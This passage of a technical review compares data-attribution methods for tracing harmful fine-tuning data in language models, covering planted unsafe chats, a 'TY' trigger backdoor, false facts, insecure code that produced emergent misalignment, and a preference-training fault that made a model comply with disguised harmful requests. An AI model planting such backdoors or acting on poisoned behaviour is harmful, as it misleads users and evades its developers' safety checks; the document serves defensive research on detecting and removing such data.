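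Cosine similarity beat the dot product on average for every model. This does not necessarily contradict the argument that a diagnosis should keep the size of the gradient, because the labels record only which examples came from the unsafe set, not how far each one moved the model. A method therefore scores no better for ranking an influential bad example above a weak one.

*DATE-LM* provides little evidence on whether a method's rank at selection predicts its rank at detection, because only hidden states, LESS and GradCos were tested on both tasks. On the 8B model, they finished in that order on average at selection, and again at detection without refusals. With refusals, GradCos ranked above LESS. Three methods would finish in the same order by chance one time in six, and the differences at selection are within the noise.

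The absolute results are more useful to the developer. LESS was no better than random data at selection, but its AUPRC at detection was 0.627, far above the chance level of less than 0.01. A method that fails to improve a benchmark score may therefore still find planted examples, because they only have to stand out from the rest of the data, whereas selection requires examples that add to what the model can already do.

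A third task in the benchmark uses false facts. The team took questions about 20 entities and replaced the answer in half of each entity's training examples, for instance changing "Microsoft" to "Google". The queries were questions to which the model consistently gave the planted false answer. On the 8B model, GradCos placed 62.6% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 62.5% for hidden states, 49.1% for LESS and 31.3% for BM25. Gradients matched hidden states on this task but had been clearly worse at finding unsafe chats.

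### Long answers make noisy queries

In the unsafe-chat tests, the queries came from the same datasets as the planted examples. A developer usually starts instead with an answer that the model produced. When *DATE-LM* used the model's own most unsafe answers as the query, detection got much worse. On Pythia-1B, without refusals, the score for LESS fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-Response, which is no better than a random order, from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench, and from 0.388 to 0.097 on ToxicChat. The other gradient methods did about as badly.

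Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, had found the same problem and offered an explanation. The gradient of an answer combines the gradients of its tokens, and most tokens in a long unsafe answer are ordinary words. To measure the effect, they ranked the training data by the gradient of one token at a time. Words such as "and", "the" and "on" gave an AUPRC of 0.07 or less, compared with 0.13 to 0.27 for words such as "poison", "commit" and "weapon".

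Pan and colleagues also combined the gradients of the best tokens. Adding more tokens improved detection at first and then made it worse. This result supports the explanation, but the developer couldn't copy the method, because choosing the best tokens required checking which ones found the planted examples.

Their own method, DABUF, instead changes the query for long answers, replacing the model's output with unsafe examples from the training data. To find these, Llama Guard flags fewer than 200 of more than 40,000 training examples, and people then confirm by hand which of those are unsafe. DABUF scores examples much as LESS does, using only the last checkpoint.

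The test data contained either 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat or 65 from XSTest-Response, along with more than 100 refusals. The unsafe examples made up about 0.2% of the total. The paper reports the share as below 0.025%, which does not match its own counts. The table shows the AUPRC.

| Method | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.117 | 0.118 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.303 | 0.825 |
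| WildGuard | 0.445 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3-8B, own answers as query | 0.047 | 0.354 |
| Llama-3-8B, DABUF | 0.520 | 0.741 |
| Gemma-2-9B, own answers as query | 0.041 | 0.119 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DABUF | 0.491 | 0.641 |

Changing the query greatly improved detection in every case. DABUF beat the classifiers on ToxicChat but not on XSTest-Response, where the harm is explicit and more similar to the classifiers' training data.

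The lead on ToxicChat may be partly an artefact of how the query was chosen. DABUF's query examples come from the training set, and the published recall of 52.6% corresponds to 51 of all 97 planted examples. The query examples therefore seem to be counted among those to find, and they naturally resemble the query they belong to. *DATE-LM*, which shares two researchers with this study, used held-out queries on a similar mixture of ToxicChat examples and refusals. With Llama-3.1-8B, LESS scored 0.258 there, while WildGuard scored 0.551. The training settings also differ, so the query may not explain the whole reversal.

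DABUF also assumes that someone can recognize a few of the bad examples. Twenty were enough to beat both Llama Guard and WildGuard on ToxicChat, and that many are easy to find when the data contains obvious abuse. But if the responsible pairs look harmless, the classifier will not flag them, and the people checking its list will not see them.

Short answers avoid the problem. In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models to name a person's occupation from a biography. They planted 150 biographies of female physicians, with the answer changed to "nurse", among 10,000 correct examples. The query was 50 of the model's own biased answers, each just the name of an occupation. DABUF reached an AUPRC of 0.474 with Llama-3-8B and 0.530 with Gemma-2-9B, while comparing text embeddings reached 0.089. The gap was smaller among the 100 top-ranked examples, where DABUF found 61 and 67 planted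 examples, respectively, and the embeddings found 50.

The false-fact test in *DATE-LM* fits this pattern, since its queries were also short answers from the model. Long answers may also work if the query subtracts what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues built a judge-weighted query from the model's own answers, and it still did well at separating bad advice from good, though half of their data was bad.

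### A better detector does not always make a safer model

Both studies also removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. In *DATE-LM*, WildGuard was the better detector on average, but removing the 30 examples LESS ranked highest led to fewer fully unsafe answers than removing WildGuard's top 30. This held for all three models and all three planted sets. Pan and colleagues found the same with DABUF in all four comparisons. Gradient scores may therefore identify the planted examples that affect the model most, which detection scores do not measure.

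The evidence is limited, however. Pan and colleagues tested each retrained model on only 20 or 30 prompts, so rates of 5% and 15% can mean one unsafe answer and three. Neither study reports what happens after removing random examples. In *DATE-LM*, the hidden-state comparison detected the planted JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly on the 8B model, yet removing the 30 examples it ranked highest raised the rate of fully unsafe answers from 60% to 74%. Removing about 30 of the 70 planted examples should not make a model less safe, so chance differences between runs could be as large as the differences between methods.

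### Gradients of activations

Li and colleagues argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that parameter gradients are the wrong thing to compare, because each example's effect is spread thinly over a huge number of weights. Their method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), uses a model's activations instead. It describes each example by two vectors from a single layer:

$$h(z) = \big[\,H_{\text{last}}(z),\; \nabla_{H}\ell(z)_{\text{first}}\,\big]$$

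$H_{\text{last}}(z)$ is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which summarizes the request. $\nabla_{H}\ell(z)_{\text{first}}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state of the first response token, which gives the direction that state would have to move to make the response more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between $h(z)$ and $h(q)$. Li and colleagues choose the layer by comparing the hidden states of neighbouring layers on a small sample and taking the point where they differ most. If no layer stands out, they use the last one.

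Each example's record is short because its length depends on the width of a layer, not the number of trainable parameters. For a fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours.

They tested RepT on LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with three kinds of planted data:

- **Harmful content:** 250 harmful examples among 4,750 clean ones.
- **A backdoor:** they put the trigger "TY" before the prompt in 5% of 5,000 examples and changed the sentiment of the response.
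- **False facts:** 100 examples among 900 clean ones, which replaced silver's symbol Ag with Na, or Canada with Korea.

The planted data clearly changed the models. With Llama-3-8B, for instance, the share of harmful test prompts that succeeded rose from 11.4% to 100%, and the backdoor worked in 99.5% of tests, up from 0%. These tests therefore avoid the weakness of the JailbreakBench test, in which the planted examples had little effect.

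The table averages the AUPRC over the three models. The study cuts off the precision-recall curve at a fixed number of top-ranked examples, so its values are not directly comparable with those of the other studies. A random ranking would score about 0.05 on the first two tasks and 0.1 on the others.

| Method | Harmful content | Backdoor | Ag → Na | Canada → Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
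| DataInf | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| TracIn | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| TracIn, normalized by layer | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| LESS | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LoGra | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

LESS was the best of the parameter-gradient methods on harmful content, but it has the lowest score in the table on Ag → Na, probably because of response length. The planted false facts are single sentences, whose gradients tend to have large norms, so a dot product already scores them higher. LESS corrects for gradient norm, which removes that advantage. The same correction can therefore help in one test and hurt in another, even with the same models and software.

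RepT's nearly perfect scores call for some caution, because half of its description of an example depends only on the prompt. In the backdoor test, every planted prompt and every query starts with "TY". In the harmful-content test, the planted prompts are harmful requests, while the clean ones come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. A method could do very well on both tests by recognizing the prompt, without any information about how training on the example affected the model.

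The study's main comparison includes no non-gradient method, so it doesn't show how well recognition alone would perform. In an ablation that scores each half of the description separately, the two together work better than either alone. But in *DATE-LM*, hidden states alone reached 0.989 on the 8B model when only the planted examples contained unsafe requests, and 0.585 when the data also included refusals to similar requests. RepT has not been tested with such refusals in the data. It might do better than hidden states alone, because a refusal usually starts with a different word than a compliant answer, and the gradient half would reflect that difference.

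### Insecure code and unrelated harmful answers

In all of these tests, the planted examples and the query are about similar subjects. In emergent misalignment the subjects differ, since a model fine-tuned on insecure code may praise dictators or suggest robbing a bank. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients link such responses to the insecure code.

One test used two models that others had already fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. Each model answered open questions unrelated to programming, and a Claude model picked out the clearly misaligned answers. SimpleLoRIF then scored the 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average similarity to those answers. Because the two sets of code look alike, the method cannot easily separate them by shared wording or format.

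They repeated the test with the models from before the insecure-code training, and with each model scoring the other's harmful answers. The table gives the AUC.

| Model that computes the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC before fine-tuning | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
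| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The result for Mistral is strong for such an indirect connection. For Qwen, an insecure example outscores a secure one only about 60% of the time, which is too rarely to identify individual examples. When Mistral's answers are used as the query with Qwen's gradients, the secure example scores higher in about three of every four pairs. A developer who borrowed harmful answers from another model could therefore remove the wrong half of the data.

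Before fine-tuning, every result was close to chance or slightly below it. Other untuned Qwen2.5-Coder models did little better, with AUCs from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the connection appears only after the model becomes misaligned. If so, scores from the original model would not have identified the insecure code as harmful in advance, though they might still help with more direct kinds of harm.

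The change could also have arisen because the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. The test therefore compares familiar examples with new ones as well as insecure code with secure code. A model that has learned to write insecure code gives the secure version a lower probability. A training step on that version would push the model back towards its original state, which could also make the harmful answers less likely. The secure examples would then score low, and the AUC would be high even if the insecure examples barely resembled the harmful answers. Scoring insecure examples that the model had never trained on would help to separate the two explanations.

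### The negative result of 2024

The table below shows the main results next to those of the best non-gradient method in the same test. For studies that used several models, the table shows results for one model, except in the insecure-code test.

| Study | Model | Planted data | Gradient method | Score | Best non-gradient baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DATE-LM* | Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe chats | LESS | AUPRC 0.627 | Hidden states, 0.989 |
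| *DATE-LM* | Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe chats, with refusals in the clean data | GradCos | AUPRC 0.442 | WildGuard, 0.817 |
| *DATE-LM* | Llama-3.1-8B | False facts | GradCos | Recall in top 50, 0.626 | Hidden states, 0.625 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | ToxicChat | DABUF | AUPRC 0.520 | WildGuard, 0.445 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | XSTest-Response | DABUF | AUPRC 0.741 | WildGuard, 0.859 |
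| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Biased occupations | DABUF | AUPRC 0.474 | Text embeddings, 0.089 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Harmful content | RepT | AUPRC 1.000 | None in the main comparison |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Backdoor | RepT | AUPRC 1.000 | None in the main comparison |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | False facts (Ag → Na) | RepT | AUPRC 0.998 | None in the main comparison |
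| Reddy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | SimpleLoRIF | AUC 0.604 | None |
| Reddy and colleagues | Mistral Small 24B | Insecure code | SimpleLoRIF | AUC 0.865 | None |

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, which the same four researchers wrote a year before RepT, found that DataInf was worse than comparing hidden states at finding harmful examples. They argued that changes in parameters are a poor guide to changes in behaviour.

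Later tests confirm the result for DataInf. In a follow-up by the same researchers, it found almost none of the harmful examples, and on false facts it did worse than TracIn, which has no curvature correction. *DATE-LM* provides independent evidence. On its two smaller models, DataInf's average was at most 0.04 above that of the plain dot product and always below that of hidden states. DataInf was nearly perfect on JailbreakBench when the clean data contained no refusals, but so was every other gradient method on those models, and this success disappeared when the clean data did contain refusals. It was much like DataInf's original success on template-built maths problems.

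There is less support for the broader claim that gradients cannot find harmful data. LESS and GradCos did far better than chance on unsafe chats, and DABUF clearly beat text embeddings on the biased occupations, where no ready-made classifier existed. For ordinary toxic content, though, a moderation classifier is a better first choice because it takes less work and usually finds more. Gradients are more useful when the harmful examples don't look harmful. Of these studies, only the insecure-code test is close to that case, and it has no non-gradient baseline.

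## Tests by removing examples and training again

The developer needs to know whether the harmful advice would disappear if they deleted the highest-scoring pairs and trained the model again. Five studies from 2026 used this kind of test. In four, removing examples with high gradient scores reduced an unwanted behaviour, though sometimes by only a few percentage points. In the fifth, Rosser and Lee found that for most of the behaviours they studied, no method of choosing which examples to delete worked better than deleting them at random.

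### When all the training data is bad

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with a rank-32 adapter on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and scored the examples with their judge-weighted query. Because every example was bad, the scores could work only if they separated more consequential examples from less consequential ones. They then removed a fifth of the data and trained again, with 12 runs per condition.

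| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Highest attribution scores | about 40% |
| Lowest attribution scores | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

A fall of five points is a poor result for a developer who wants the behaviour gone, but the remaining 4,720 examples were also all bad advice. The gap of almost 15 points between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth is more informative. Both groups of models trained on the same amount of bad career advice, so the gap comes from which examples they saw.

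High-scoring examples were also better at producing misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples, about 18 steps) led to slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset, while selected sets of that size gave rates from 20% to 60%. When Paulo and colleagues repeated small selections to match the full run's number of training steps, the top 1% (59 examples) recovered most of the misalignment and the bottom 1% caused hardly any.

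These comparisons use the two ends of the ranking, so the team also cut the whole ranking into tenths and trained separate models on each. Models trained on the top tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than those trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the bottom tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The rate fell overall from the top tenth to the bottom, though not at every step.

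It is less clear what makes an example consequential. One of the highest-scoring replies tells a digital marketer to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. One of the lowest-scoring replies recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for an advanced one. A language model rated the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence, and those two ratings correlated moderately with the attribution scores. But choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by attribution score did. Training loss and length predicted very little.

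Some low-scoring examples may have a weaker training effect overall. Models trained on the lowest-scoring fifth gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset, so they had learned less of this narrow habit as well as less of the broad one.

EK-FAC, which corrects for curvature, was only slightly better than plain cosine similarity at the last checkpoint across the three advice datasets (career, cars and education). Cosine similarity took far less computation, so the developer has good reason to start with it.

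### Mixtures of good and bad examples

Text classifiers have an easier job on real data, because it also contains good examples. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad career advice in equal parts, WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly and EK-FAC did less well. Their account of the retraining results is inconsistent, because they write that WildGuard could change the misalignment rate as well as EK-FAC could, and then that EK-FAC filtered the data better. The fairest reading is that EK-FAC had a small advantage. According to their appendix, removing EK-FAC's top 20% left the models slightly less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard did, even though WildGuard removed more of the bad examples.

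Neither method could have done much at that removal size, because even if all the removed examples were bad, three-eighths of the remaining data would still be bad advice. The difference between good and bad data was much clearer when the team trained only on the 20% that each method ranked safest. Both selections produced models with no misalignment, although 4% of EK-FAC's selection was mislabelled.

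Kowal and colleagues tested four datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme political opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and maths solutions with mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on each, and a language model rated the results for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They compared four scores. Two used EK-FAC, with either the model's most trait-like answers or a trait direction as the query. The other two were the activation scores derived from the trait-direction formula, which take little compute.

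Removing the examples with the highest scores substantially reduced the trait. Training only on the top 10–20% often made it stronger than training on the whole mixture did. Qwen had an evil score of about 1 out of 100 after training on the whole insecure-code mixture, and roughly ten times that after training on a selected subset.

EK-FAC with the trait direction as the query beat ordinary EK-FAC on every dataset and for both traits. The scores that need less compute sometimes did even better. For Qwen's sycophancy, the score that compares a training response with the model's own response was the best of the four on opinions and medical advice. But on the maths mistakes, the simplest activation score sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model "evil". Gradients therefore helped most when the training data least resembled the behaviour.

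Kowal and colleagues did not compare any of these scores with a text classifier, and they do not discuss a control that removes examples at random. Removing the bad half of a mixture is bound to help, so their results are better evidence of how the four scores rank than of how much any of them adds to ordinary filtering.

They also tried a real dataset, the English part of Open Assistant, of which 2–3% is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67. Training only on the 5% that the simplest activation score ranked as safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same benchmark score of 67. This result is useful, but safety fell as the amount of training data grew, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data. Checking this would require a comparison with a model trained on a random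 5%.

Rosser and Lee directly compared gradients with text-based methods. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, removed half of the mixture according to each method's ranking, and trained again. One method was a linear probe for the behaviour. Another compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations for each document and for the behaviour. The third was a language model that read and rated every document.

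| Ranking method | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC beat random removal by less than two points. It found more of the bad examples than the activation method, yet left the model with twice as much misalignment. In Paulo and colleagues' advice mixture, EK-FAC found fewer bad examples than the classifier, but the set it found had more effect on the model. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this reversal. It is still evidence against any general claim that gradient scores find the examples that matter most.

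The judge succeeded because risky financial advice looks nothing like ordinary chat. A developer with data like this should start by having a language model read it.

### A behaviour from preference training

In most of the tests so far, researchers planted the bad examples. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied a fault that arose by accident in OLMo 2, a family of open models. Before training on preference data, the 7B model refused harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused them when they were stated plainly, but complied about 7.6% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The researchers discovered the fault by grouping prompts and training examples with similar activation changes, without knowing in advance what they would find.

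The preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than the supervised fine-tuning considered so far. Each of its 378,341 examples has one prompt and two responses, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. In many of the highest-ranked examples, the user made a harmful request, and the accepted response complied while the rejected one refused, so training on them made compliance more likely.

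For each pair $d$, with prompt $p_d$, accepted response $r_d^+$ and rejected response $r_d^-$, Xiao and Aranguri compute

$$\text{score}(d)=\cos\big(\bar a(p_d,r_d^+)-\bar a(p_d,r_d^-),\;v\big)$$

Here $\bar a$ is the pre-DPO model's average activation at layer 20 over a response's tokens. The vector $v$ is the average difference between harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts that triggered the fault. A high score means the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the harmful responses differ from the harmless ones.

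They compared this score with LESS, using the same 150 prompts for the query. They kept LESS's warmup run on 5% of the data, rank-128 adapter and Adam updates, but replaced the usual loss with the DPO loss. The gradient of that loss points along the accepted response's gradient minus the rejected response's, so this version of LESS automatically uses a bad-minus-good query. Another baseline was a language-model judge that rated the toxicity of both responses.

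The researchers then removed the top-ranked pairs or switched their labels, so that the rejected response became the accepted one, and repeated DPO. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts, with 100 responses to each. The percentage was 7.63% with the original data.

| Change to the data | Pairs changed | Random | LESS | Activation score | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
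| Removal | 3,000 | 6.78 | 3.75 | 5.13 | 3.48 |
| Removal | 12,000 | 8.18 | 3.10 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| Removal | 30,000 | 6.67 | 5.78 | 2.86 | 3.61 |
| Label switching | 3,000 | 7.68 | 6.71 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| Label switching | 12,000 | 5.16 | 2.57 | 6.33 | 4.63 |
| Label switching | 30,000 | 4.96 | 2.51 | 1.66 | 3.73 |

Xiao and Aranguri report that their activation score outperformed LESS, reducing the behaviour by 63% when they removed 30,000 pairs and by 78% when they switched the labels of 30,000 pairs. LESS achieved 24% and 67% with the same number of pairs. LESS often did better with smaller changes. Removing its top 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, cut the behaviour by half, and removing 12,000 cut it by 59%. With 12,000 switched labels, LESS reduced the behaviour much more than the activation score did.

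These are good results for gradient similarity, and closer to what a developer needs than the results on bad advice, because deleting a small part of a large, varied dataset prevented much of a behaviour that nobody had planted. But the error margins reflect differences between prompts, not between training runs. The random controls for removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%, so small gaps in the table mean little.

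The table also shows why label switching needs controls. Switching 30,000 random labels reduced the behaviour by about a third, perhaps because so many wrong labels weaken everything that DPO teaches. Performance on school maths problems also fell from 72.5% to about 68% when 30,000 labels were switched, whether a method selected them or they were random, while removing examples had no such effect.

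LESS did worse when Xiao and Aranguri used it to remove 30,000 pairs than when they used it to remove 12,000. They suspect that gradients become unreliable for examples that are less similar to the query, while activations still reflect meaning. They did not test this, and it does not fit their table well, because LESS did no worse when they switched 30,000 labels than when they switched 12,000.

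They then tried removing whole sources. Twenty language models had written the responses, and some appeared unusually often among the top 3,000 pairs. Removing every pair that involved the four most over-represented models reduced the harmful rate to 3.28% with the LESS ranking and 2.33% with the activation score. A variant of the activation score that uses the closest of the 150 prompts instead of their average reached 1.17%. However, the amount of data removed differed greatly. The four models chosen with that variant had written the accepted response in at least 24% of all pairs, compared with 13% for the four chosen with LESS. Without random removals of the same sizes, the comparison cannot show which method is better for choosing sources to remove. Finding a faulty source would still help a developer avoid the same problem in the next dataset.

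Computing the activation scores took 12 hours on an H100 GPU, and LESS took 128 hours. The judge cost the most, about $500, compared with $320 for LESS and $30 for the activation score.

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues removed examples from Tulu 3, the largest supervised dataset in these studies. They used SimpleLoRIF to compare all 939,343 examples with 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They grouped the unsafe responses into clusters and compared each example with the cluster centres, instead of averaging the responses into one query. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores to create a new dataset, SafeTulu.

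They then fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu, with three runs each, and measured how often an automated attack made them comply with harmful requests. Each baseline also removed 20% of the data, chosen at random, by a language-model judge's ratings, or by an earlier gradient method from He and colleagues. That method subtracts an example's similarity to safe responses from its similarity to harmful ones. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent.

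| Model trained | Full dataset | Random removal | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

Reddy and colleagues summarize this as a fall of "up to 22%". That is the relative fall for Qwen, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger relative fall, about 40%, but its rate fell by only 4.7 points, and removing examples at random lowered it by two points.

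SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rates for another attack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation. These rates were 3.0 to 6.7 points lower than with the full dataset. Scores on general knowledge, code and maths usually stayed close to those of models trained on the full dataset.

This is the clearest case in which the gradient method beat a language model judge that read the text. Much of Tulu 3 looks harmless, so the judge had little basis for choosing what to remove. It removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three groups of maths problems, while the gradient method removed between 7.9% and 19.4%, depending on the group.

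The result does not mean that every removed example was harmful. SafeTulu lost about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two sources that teach models how to handle harmful requests. One removed example is a one-sentence refusal. The scores may have picked it because it answers a harmful request, much as attribution methods flagged refusals in the tests with planted examples. Deleting some of these refusals could have made the model less safe, while other deletions improved safety by more.

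Reddy and colleagues found that maths examples in which a program had crashed were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among those they kept. In another subset, simple requests for a Python function were 1.74 times as common. They suggest that short, direct tasks may teach a model to comply immediately, but stress that this is only a possibility. Removing just one of these groups and retraining would test it.

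### Using one model's scores to filter another model's data

The SafeTulu scores came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, yet the filtered data also helped Llama and Olmo models, including one more than ten times as large. If this holds generally, a developer can score a dataset once with a small model and reuse the scores for many other models.

Paulo and colleagues found that scores borrowed from another model worked clearly worse. They scored the bad-advice datasets with ten more models, from one to 14 billion parameters. In every model, removing the top fifth of examples by its own scores left less misalignment than removing the bottom fifth. But the models ranked the examples differently. The rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and it was sometimes negative on career and education advice. Two training runs of the same model had correlations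 of 0.75 to 0.85.

Retraining gave similar results. When the team filtered OLMo's data with scores from other models, removal usually still had an effect in the intended direction, but a smaller one than with OLMo's own scores. The same was true for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models from the same family were not reliably better substitutes than those from other families. Within Qwen 2.5, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model produced only about half the gap that the seven-billion-parameter model's own scores did.

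The two studies' results may differ because the scores had to make different distinctions. In SafeTulu, they had to separate broad kinds of data in a varied collection, while in the advice datasets they had to rank examples that were all similar and all bad. Broad distinctions may carry over between models more easily than fine ones. SafeTulu's main comparison also leaves out scores from the models being trained, which might have worked even better.

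### Ordinary assistant behaviours that survive filtering

Rosser and Lee expected to be able to filter out ordinary habits of a chat model. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage that follows general pretraining and includes code, maths and some instruction data. They then trained a rank-64 adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model developers' instruction-tuning data.

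They chose seven behaviours: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, mentioning ethical frameworks, leaning towards liberal views, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest by EK-FAC, a probe, an activation method or a language-model judge. A judge then rated the retrained model's answers to 100 questions.

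Targeted removal clearly reduced only refusal, for which the probe and the judge worked best. For the other behaviours, it generally did no better than random removal. One apparent success, with a probe for ethical frameworks, came from a failed training run, as shown by the model also scoring like the original on all the other behaviours.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the documents contain "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", and even 10% of the data is 50 times that amount. But the removed 10% may not have included all of these documents, because the judge was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs, such as deference to the user. Deleting every document with the phrase would have been a more direct test.

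Rosser and Lee ran such a test for bold text. They deleted every bold marker from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text did not fall. Bad scores cannot explain this result, because the deletion used no scores.

They propose two explanations. The behaviours may come from weak effects spread over nearly all the data, so no small group of examples is responsible. Or the model may have learned the behaviours before fine-tuning, as part of one or more assistant personas that almost any chat data can bring out.

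They trained the model only on coding problems, and then only on reasoning and science problems. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared, though bold text and validating feelings were weaker. Adding the top-ranked 25% of refusal documents to the coding data brought refusal back, and removing the same documents from the full data reduced it.

The coding-only result fits both explanations, because every coding example might also push the model slightly towards the other behaviours. Rosser and Lee therefore looked for the behaviours in the original model. Starting its reasoning with "Okay," moved its scores towards the fine-tuned model's on most behaviours and closed the gap entirely on some, but had no effect on refusal. They also gave both models the beginning of an answer, cut off just before the behaviour appeared. The original model continued much as the fully tuned one did for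 every behaviour except refusal and validating feelings.

The refusal result therefore supports the idea that removal works for behaviours the model actually learns during fine-tuning. Validating feelings is a counterexample, because the model seems to have learned it during fine-tuning too, yet removal failed. When Rosser and Lee started from the model before mid-training, removing 10% of the data reduced this behaviour more than it had with the mid-trained model, so mid-training may have prepared the model to learn the behaviour from very little further data. However, models with lower behaviour scores often gave less usable answers in general, so the reduction may partly come from the model being a worse assistant.

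The same problem affects the main experiment, where only 49% of the fine-tuned model's answers counted as usable replies from an assistant, compared with 98% for the published OLMo model. A behaviour score can rise simply because the model has learned to stay on the task. This favours the persona explanation for these measurements, but removal might still work better in a full-sized training run.

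### Explaining the disagreement

The difference between narrow and mixed data explains only part of the disagreement. Rosser and Lee's judge eliminated misalignment in the finance mixture but did no better than chance on most assistant habits, so the kind of behaviour clearly matters. Their EK-FAC scores barely beat random removal even in the finance mixture, so the scores' failure on the assistant habits is weaker evidence. Mixed data also doesn't always prevent success, since gradient-based removal worked on the preference data and Tulu 3, which were both large and varied.

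A more promising explanation is that removal works when the model lacked the behaviour before training. OLMo 2 almost never complied with the disguised harmful requests before DPO, and OLMo 3 did not refuse more when Rosser and Lee prompted it to act like an assistant. Removal worked in both cases. Their experiments with the original model test this explanation directly, though on one family of models and with one unexplained exception. Developers can run a similar check by giving the base model the start of an answer. If it continues with the harmful medical advice, deleting fine-tuning data may not help much.

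Redundancy clearly affects the bad-advice experiments, where a random 5% of the data reproduces the whole effect. It is a less convincing explanation for the results on assistant habits. If a large block of similar examples had taught a habit, targeted removal should eventually have weakened it more than random removal, once most of the block was gone. Rosser and Lee tested this for the habit of presenting both sides by removing more and more of the judge's top-ranked documents. The behaviour declined at the same rate as with random removal. This result covers only one behaviour and one ranking method, but it fits widely spread effects or an existing habit better than a block of near-copies.

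Kowal and colleagues tested query quality more directly. They kept the data and the curvature correction the same and changed only the query. Using the trait direction as the query gave better results than using the model's worst answers, and the two rankings had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. But the worst-answers query did not subtract good answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trait direction would beat the judge-weighted query of Paulo and colleagues.

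In the SafeTulu experiments, the contrastive method performed worse than plain similarity with unsafe responses. This seems to contradict the argument for subtracting good answers, but the methods also differ in other ways, including the use of clusters. Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of questions mattered little. For example, queries about everyday advice also worked for questions about the model's worldview.

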